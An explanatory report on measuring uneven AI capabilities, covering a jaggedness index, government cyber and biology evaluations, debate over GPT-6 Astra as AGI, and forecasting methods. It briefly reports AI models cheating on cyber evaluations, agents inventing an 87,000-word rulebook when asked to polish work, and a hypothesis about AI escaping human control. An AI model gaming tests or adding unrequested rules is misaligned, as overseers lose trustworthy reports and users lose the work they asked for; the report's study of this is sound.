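| Result | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
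|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: coherence and persuasiveness (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 32% higher quality. On the brand question, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. The introduction to prompting seems to have made this worse, although the difference between the two AI groups was only borderline significant. AI also made the wrong recommendations more persuasive to graders, who did not know the correct answer, so a manager might miss the mistake.

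The experiment included only one task that GPT-4 was bad at, and the researchers chose it for that reason. The experiment is good evidence that uneven abilities can mislead skilled professionals, but it does not show how often this happens. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

Later studies found that the benefit of AI depends on the user as well as the task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare three of them. In customer support, AI mostly helped less skilled workers. On law school exams, it greatly helped the weakest students, but the strongest did worse with it. Among small-business owners in Kenya, the pattern was reversed, and those who were already struggling did worse when they followed its advice.

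### The jaggedness index

In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing a system's result on each task with the results of a group of people. (This is Dan Altman of DeepMind, not OpenAI's Sam Altman.) If x is the system's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, the system's standardised result is

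z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means that the system is one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The researchers cap z at a limit C in both directions, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme result does not dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped results over all N tasks:

J = √((1/N) · Σ (z_i − z̄)²)

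Here z̄ is the average of the capped results. J is 0 if a system is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed C.

The paper works through an example with two Gemini models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
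| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averages (1.99 − 1.02) / 2, or 0.49. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the results, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro averages 1.38 and has an index of 0.91. It did better on both tests, and its results were more even because it improved more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

Two tasks are enough to illustrate the method, but not to show how even the models' abilities are in general. The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The paper treats the people in its AIME comparison as experts. If it had used average adults, both models might have reached the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their indexes would have been 2.01 and 1.26.

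A test's maximum score also affects the index. A perfect AIME score gives a z of 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, so a system that made no mistakes would have an index of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the maximum on AIME, so its lead in mathematics had little room to grow. Saturation can therefore make a system look more even than it is.

Evaluators also have to choose which tasks to include. Morris and colleagues suggest three ways to do so:

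- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, give a manageable list of ten to twenty categories, but it is uncertain how well they predict practical work.
- Practical skills, such as coding and writing, are easier for users to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 of them.
- The tasks people actually use AI for are useful to policymakers, but they change as AI spreads, so the measure lags behind.

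The index is also a single number, so it can hide the same things as an overall score. Suppose systems A and B each match the average adult on nine out of ten abilities. A is three standard deviations above average at breaking into computers, and B is three below average at remembering instructions. Their overall averages, 0.3 and −0.3, both look ordinary, and both systems have an index of 0.90. A regulator should worry about A and an employer should worry about B, but they would need the separate results to see why.

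### Why the comparison is with people

Equal ability at two tasks is hard to define without an outside comparison. Scores of 90% on an easy vocabulary test and 40% on a hard physics test may be typical of an educated adult, even though they look uneven. Comparing each score with human results on the same test gives the two a common unit.

People's abilities are uneven too. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. The index treats this pattern as smooth, so a machine that shared it would get a low score. This choice has a practical basis because people expect a colleague who does difficult analysis well to manage the easier parts of the job, and Morris and colleagues warn that users may make the same assumption about an AI system after seeing what it does best.

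The comparison works badly for skills that people lack. If nobody can do a task, human scores have no spread to divide by. The cap keeps the index finite but also hides growth, since a system that improves from 3 to 10 standard deviations above the human average gets the same capped result. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose have a similar limit, because a system can't outperform more than 100% of the people in the sample. For a dangerous skill, progress beyond the best human may matter most.

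The method also compares a model alone with people who have no tools, although both use tools in most real work. Morris and colleagues accept that measuring the whole system, including its tools and interface, may be more useful in practice.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines unevenness without comparing models to people, as the variance across capabilities in the gains a model makes during training. A model that gains 30 points in coding and 10 in planning has developed unevenly. If it gains 20 in each, the measure is zero, even if the model ends up far better than people at coding and far worse at planning. This measure could help developers study how training produces unevenness, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know where a system will fail. It also requires a common unit for coding and planning. The paper is theoretical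 and leaves open which capabilities to measure and how.

### Overlooking a dangerous skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models separately in several fields where they could do serious harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows how much the results differed. On open-ended biology questions, the best models scored up to 60% higher than people with doctorates. Their advice on laboratory experiments that had gone wrong scored almost 90% higher than that of human experts. But in computer security, the best models completed only about half of the tasks suited to an apprentice. 2025 was the first year AISI tested a model that could complete at least one task requiring ten years' experience.

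Rating these models "apprentice level" because of their security results would have overlooked their skill in biology. Rating them "doctorate level" would have overstated their skill at hacking and even at some parts of biology, since they still struggled to complete one common type of genetic design from start to finish. The report gives the best result in each field, which may come from different models, so it describes the state of the art rather than any one system.

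The security results were out of date within months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's main set, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. A newer version of the model also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one of which no model had completed before. Some of these successes may have come from shortcuts, because AISI later found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

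The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes similar comparisons between individual models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model and several American ones, including these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
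| CTF Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

An average of the science and mathematics scores would put GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. Part of this contrast arises because the mathematics test is saturated, meaning it is too easy to separate any of these models. But the two security tests are not saturated, and GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles and much worse at developing attacks, so even "cyber skill" covers more than one ability.

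An average can also hide what a model sometimes achieves. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights, on an attack against a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

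If the model's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. One success is too few to estimate the rate well, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The result still gives a company with weak defences a reason for concern that comparing averages does not.

### Trusting a system with the wrong job

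The consultants who accepted GPT-4's advice on the brand question made the opposite error. The model helped with most of the firm's work, but it lacked the judgement needed for this task. Newer systems are far more capable but still uneven. The six profiled in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, for example, were on average much stronger in factual knowledge than in planning.

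Scientific software is a recent example. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases. The agents could update and speed up old research programs but could not judge whether the science was right, so much of the work shifted from writing code to checking results.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to explain why average quality can mislead a user. The pillars are the things a model knows, and the planks between them are its guesses, which are less reliable over longer gaps. Suppose that the bridge alternates between gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 20% of the walk on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so the average gap they experience is

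0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A user who can accept gaps of up to 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the average of 5 metres that the bridge was safe. If the pillars are scattered at random, the difference is larger, and the gap a user lands in is on average twice as long as the average gap.

Doubling the number of pillars reduces the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. Every part of the bridge is safer, but the user still spends 80% of the walk on the longer gaps. Gans uses this to explain how models can improve greatly on benchmarks and still fail in surprising places. But a user who can see the pillars can cross the short gaps and avoid the long ones, so even an unreliable model can be valuable to someone who knows its weaknesses.

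The bridge is a theoretical model, and the problem it illustrates affects only some benchmarks. The average of 5 metres counts each gap once, regardless of its length. A benchmark that drew tasks at random from a user's own work would give the figure the user experiences, 6.8 metres, but it would still not show which tasks the user should avoid giving to the AI.

### What jaggedness may mean for safety and policy

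Morris and colleagues think that uneven abilities could increase some risks and reduce others. A system with superhuman scientific skill but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. But a very uneven system may also need people to make up for its weaknesses, which would make it less able to escape human control than a more even system that could carry out a long plan alone.

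A falling index can therefore be bad news, because it may mean that a system has lost the weakness that kept it dependent on people. The researchers recommend watching both the "floor", the general level a system reaches across abilities, and the "spikes" that rise above it. They expect a higher floor to make dangerous spikes more likely, partly because a complex attack needs reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together.

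They apply similar reasoning to jobs. Uneven systems may mostly help workers, who remain better at some parts of the job. Smoother systems may have little effect until they cost less than employees, and then replace those employees quickly. Spikes could also matter well before AGI. A system that excelled at programming could speed up AI research even if it produced few original ideas, and a sudden advance in finding software flaws could endanger banks or power grids before their defenders were ready. Governments that tracked the fastest-growing skills would have more time to prepare.

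These are all hypotheses. The paper has no data connecting the index to accidents, misuse or job losses, and its authors call for research on the connection. They also acknowledge that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might learn to correct its own weaknesses.

### How well overall capability predicts dangerous skills

Someone who favours a single scale can reply that the most capable models overall are usually also the most capable at dangerous tasks. The general factor in benchmark scores supports this, and so do some of the government tests. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 overall and 71% on security puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and 46%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and 32%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 and 32%. The models ranked in the same order on both measures, except that the last two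 tied on the puzzles.

This agreement is partly built in, because cyber skill makes up a fifth of the overall score. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's result on the puzzles from a subset of them. But CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 provide further support. Its overall capability was similar to that of a model from December 2025 and its cyber capability was similar to that of a model from February 2026, so the overall score understated its cyber capability by only about two months of progress.

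AI models have been improving at similar rates on cyber tasks and on software tasks in general. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, while METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Hacking is largely software work, so this similarity is weaker evidence about other dangers. General skills can also contribute to specialised ones. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools.

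But the errors can be large, and they go in both directions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests but less than half as high on security puzzles. In 2025, CAISI found that an earlier DeepSeek model was furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks. An overall level would have overstated the hacking danger from both DeepSeek models and slightly understated the danger from GLM-5.2.

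Results can differ between tasks even within one dangerous field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind the leading closed models on short security tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

Overall capability is an even poorer guide to how well a model's safeguards prevent people from misusing its skills. When AISI compared models, their GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well their safeguards resisted attacks. The effort developers had put into the safeguards seemed to matter much more.

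An overall score is a sensible way to decide which models to test first, but a low score is not a good reason to skip the tests. Company safety policies mostly follow this logic by setting separate thresholds for different dangerous skills.

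## One model judged by several measures: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some prominent people had said it was AGI and others had denied it, often citing the same test results. They used most of the ways of measuring AI capability, from single benchmarks to definitions of general intelligence.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a closed press briefing on release day by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company thought Astra probably marked the start of AGI, which its charter defines in terms of economically valuable work. In an interview, Brockman added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

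Brockman's colleagues had been more cautious. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Sam Altman had said a week earlier that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. At about the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer affected the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level concept. The two companies had replaced the AGI clause in their contract with fixed dates in April 2026, so no licence depended on his answer.

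Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. Both men benefit from excitement about Astra. Huang could still be right, but the AGI Society, a research association, noted on 10 September that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

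The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus too, who had helped to write the definition of AGI based on ten cognitive abilities but answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet. Forrester considers several of those tasks closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

### What Astra's results measure

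The AGI Society compared Astra with tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game and concluded that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, but no results for Astra, on the imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't account for. Its survey also covers Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. A language model can't take these tests without a body. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

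Astra had taken many newer benchmarks. These results come from the society's comparison and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement:

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn software flaws into attacks | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
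| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical tasks by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer specialised academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate work, to judge by the name | 41.4% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the differences between these scores don't show Astra's relative strengths. Compared with people, Astra may be no worse at automation than at mathematics. Checking this would require knowing how skilled people do on AutomationBench, since 41.4% could be above or below their average. Errors in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam also account for part of Astra's shortfall on that test.

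A test of paid work would have been the most relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI, but EconoTimes noted in October that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. Astra's scores on OSWorld and AutomationBench are some evidence about such work, but neither shows that the model outperforms people at most paid work.

Astra narrowly led Epoch AI's overall index with a score of 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra set a record of 170 on the separate mathematics index, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI had called Astra state-of-the-art in software engineering, among other fields, when it announced the model.

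Some of the launch figures also changed after publication. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies and found changes to five metrics. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI also lowered its figure for Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath from 87.8% to 78%, which increased Astra's apparent lead from about 10 points to about 20.

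The society warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had translated it into a form a computer could check. The solution is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

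### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests a system on a series of small turn-based games without giving it the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out how each game works, guess what counts as winning and plan its moves. The score depends on whether it succeeds and how few actions it needs.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to make room. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost (to the nearest $1,000) for each level of reasoning effort:

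| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

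The Provider Adapter cost less at every level of effort, so OpenAI did not get the higher score by using more computing. Astra solved nearly everything, even at the lowest settings, when its earlier reasoning was preserved. Otherwise, it seems to have lost much of what it had worked out, because its notes did not record enough.

ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, so the 99.9% score is more relevant to a customer whose software uses those features. Comparing that score with a rival's result from the standard harness would be misleading. It is arguably also the fairer score to compare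 with people's results, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves.

About 500 members of the public had played the games to provide a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even at games that both could solve.

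ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the benchmark that saturation would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

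ARC-AGI-3 soon stopped separating the leading companies' models. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The benchmark still separated these models from others, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.55% despite scoring 96.5% on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

### Conflicting reports of Astra's time horizon

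An essay on 虎嗅网 reports, without giving a source, that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. These numbers are presumably meant as METR time horizons, which do not measure how long a system works alone. METR had given an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, as Cotra wrote in March, so the essay's 12-hour figure may be an old result for that model.

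Press accounts of Kinniment and colleagues' November update for METR suggest a longer time horizon. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give a success rate.

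The two reports conflict only if the week is a 50% horizon. On METR's logistic curve, horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% imply a steepness a of

a = ln 4 / ln(720/70) ≈ 0.6

The chance of success on a 40-hour task would then be

1 / (1 + (40/12)^0.6) ≈ 33%

A system with the shorter horizon would therefore still finish about one week-long task in three. If Astra instead succeeds at half of week-long tasks, its horizon is more than three times the 12 hours in the Chinese essay. Until someone traces the 12-hour and 70-minute figures to METR, they are not good evidence about Astra.

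### Placing Astra on DeepMind's levels

DeepMind's scale leaves out physical skills, so Astra's inability to make coffee doesn't affect its rating. The scale compares systems with skilled adults, but nearly all of Astra's published results are percentages of tasks solved. Converting these into percentiles would require results from skilled adults on the same tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to providing the right kind of evidence for a rating. Nobody has practised its games, so members of the public are a reasonable comparison group. With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat their median, which supports a rating of at least Competent for learning new games. Astra would probably rate much higher in mathematics, since few professional mathematicians could solve 97.6% of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

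There is also some evidence that Astra has the metacognition DeepMind requires. 虎嗅网 describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user changing careers wanted a job-hunting website. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into. OpenAI chose and edited its demonstrations, so this shows that Astra can ask a sensible question but not how reliably it does.

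Judgement seems weaker. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America, and Faisal reports that no model met the standard on tasks that depended heavily on judgement.

Competent is a reasonable guess for Astra if "most" means a little more than half of cognitive tasks. If it means 90%, a few weak areas could keep Astra at Emerging, the level of the 2023 version of ChatGPT. There is no evidence for an Expert rating outside a few fields. An evaluator would need three things to do better than guess: the task list and the required proportion, both of which DeepMind left open, and a sample of skilled people for each task.

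### Placing Astra on OpenAI's five levels

Astra clearly qualifies as a Chatbot, and its performance in mathematics supports calling it a Reasoner. Reasoners are supposed to solve problems without tools. Astra used tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so its result there doesn't help show how far its reasoning ability extends beyond mathematics.

GPT-6 Astra also qualifies as an Agent, since it can operate a computer and carry out multi-step tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, it took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access, said it could work on one job for several days.

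Astra arguably reaches level 4 as well, because an Innovator only has to "aid in invention" and OpenAI says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the level requires inventions across science and engineering, success in mathematics isn't enough.

There is little evidence for level 5, an AI that can do the work of an organisation. The missing test is a long trial in which Astra runs an organisation with real customers, staff and bills. 虎嗅网 reports that in an earlier trial, an AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and carelessly approved requests for leave. The shop must have opened before Astra's release, so its losses are weak evidence of how Astra would do.

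Astra is therefore at level 3 or 4 out of 5 on OpenAI's scale and probably at level 2 out of 5 on DeepMind's. The ratings are compatible because a system can fill a role without matching skilled people at most tasks.

### Three researchers' views of AGI

For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed three researchers with very different standards for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. He treats generality and ability as independent, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely express themselves. Predicting text requires a model to learn a lot about the world, and once it has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, Astra is better than its predecessors, but they were AGI too.

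Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks that today's systems don't qualify. He argues that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better after reading far less. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 addresses only part of this objection, because the benchmark counts the actions a system needs in a new game but not the vast amount of text and computing used to train the system. Bach's standard also conflicts with DeepMind's principle of judging a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it.

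Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. His experience is evidence about his own work but not about mathematics, where Astra has helped solve problems that people had been stuck on for years. It is harder to test whether those contributions show creativity.

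### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives a more precise verdict on a later model, Claude Fable 5.2. He defines AGI as an AI that does "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer" as well as the majority of human experts. This is close to DeepMind's Competent level, restricted to computer work. The definition excludes most whole jobs, which also involve dealing with people and the physical world. By this standard, Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

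The model has considerable strengths. Mollick asked it to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console, and there seemed to be no public instructions for doing so. It read the code of the keyboard's two control programs and wrote six working games on the first attempt. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, using public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before learning whether the model could run the business.

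The weaknesses were in taste and judgement. Mollick asked for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick admits it is sometimes hard to tell whether the problem is the AI, the instructions or a difference in taste.

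Another case concerned when to stop working. According to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5.2 and a group of AI agents built 328 virtual 3D worlds for Mollick in two days. He then told them to stop making new worlds and polish the ones they had. A few days later, he found that the agents had created a bureaucracy to manage the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules.

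One expert ran these trials without a human comparison group or a fixed scoring rule. But the trials reveal a kind of weakness that a benchmark with definite answers would miss, since a website can have no factual errors and still be dull.

### Which disagreements were about facts

A disagreement is about facts if a better measurement could settle it. Whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is better at software engineering is a factual question, and so is how long a task Astra can complete. Whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work would also be a factual question, once OpenAI specified which work and which people it meant. Mollick's "almost" is partly factual too, because other evaluators could apply the same definition to a larger set of tasks and compare the results with those of experts.

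No measurement of Astra would settle the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach, because one's definition requires only generality and the other's requires efficient learning. The argument over ARC-AGI-3 was also largely about definitions. ARC Prize published both scores, and the remaining question was whether a model's preserved reasoning counts as part of the system under test.

The exchange between Huang and Marcus fits neither description. Neither man could show whether Huang's claim was true until Huang said what he meant by AGI.

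## What each kind of measure can forecast

Without an agreed definition of AGI, nobody can check a forecast that it will arrive by some date, or Huang's claim that it already has. People can check a useful forecast when its date comes. A forecast is also easier to make if some quantity has changed steadily and can keep changing until the event, because the forecaster can extend the trend.

Staged levels describe events that people want to forecast, such as a machine that matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, but it is hard to judge whether such a forecast came true. Two people who bet in 2023 on whether Competent AGI would exist by the end of 2026 could disagree about who won, because "most" could mean 51% or 90%. Past progress through the levels is also a poor guide to future progress, because the steps are not equal. If AI took three years to go from level 1 to level 2, it could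 take one year or ten to reach level 3.

Benchmark forecasts are much easier to settle. Anyone could check the forecast of 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 against the published scores. But benchmarks usually saturate within a few years, often long before the event people care about. A straight line through the exam scores of 8% in January 2025 and 74.2% in November 2026 would pass 100% in the summer of 2027. Someone could correctly forecast when a model would reach the maximum score and still not know whether it could do a researcher's job.

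### How wording changed experts' forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. They asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave each event a 50% chance:

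| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey put the second milestone 69 years after the first. The forecast date for the first, called high-level machine intelligence, moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

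The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. People in the occupation group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles to automation. Respondents' answers also tended to imply later dates when they estimated the probability of an event by a fixed year than when they named the year in which it would reach a fixed probability.

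All three surveys predate reasoning models, so their dates are now mainly of historical interest. The effect of wording is still a reason to be careful with any survey about a broadly defined level. Depending on the wording used, the same survey could support a headline that experts expected human-level AI "by 2047" or one that gave 2116 equally well.

### Extending an index or a time horizon

An index without a maximum avoids saturation. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. In late 2025 they extended this trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

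These weeks are longer than they sound. GPT-5 started at 2.65 units, so three years of growth at the lowest rate gives

exp(3.69 × (2.65 + 3 × 0.45) − 4.58) ≈ 26,400 minutes ≈ 440 hours

The lower end of the interval, 2.6 weeks, assumes a week of 168 hours, as does the upper end. In 40-hour working weeks, the forecast is about 71 weeks, with an interval of 11 to 126. The central figure looks too high, because growth of 0.55 units a year would give only about 8 weeks of 168 hours, or 33 working weeks.

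So far, progress has kept up with the trend. A rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At that rate, the best model 13 months later would have scored about 164, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The formula converts Astra's score into a horizon of about 36 hours, close to the working week that press accounts reported for recent models without giving a success rate.

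If a 40-hour time horizon doubled every 4.1 months from September 2026, it would reach about 2,700 hours in October 2028. Checking this directly would require tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work, and METR already considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable in May 2026. It may therefore be impossible to test the forecast with the method used to measure the trend.

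Errors also grow with the length of the forecast. With a doubling time of 4.1 months, the time horizon becomes about 2.8 times as long in six months and 440 times as long in three years. If the doubling time is really five months, the six-month forecast is too high by a fifth and the three-year forecast by a factor of three. METR used a six-month forecast to judge the safety of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It extended the time-horizon trend on aggressive assumptions and concluded that further development would pose low risk if the trend held. It added that it could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from a new algorithm.

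Such breaks have happened. Ho and colleagues calculate that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to appear and there was no sign of them in the earlier scores.

### Detecting an acceleration

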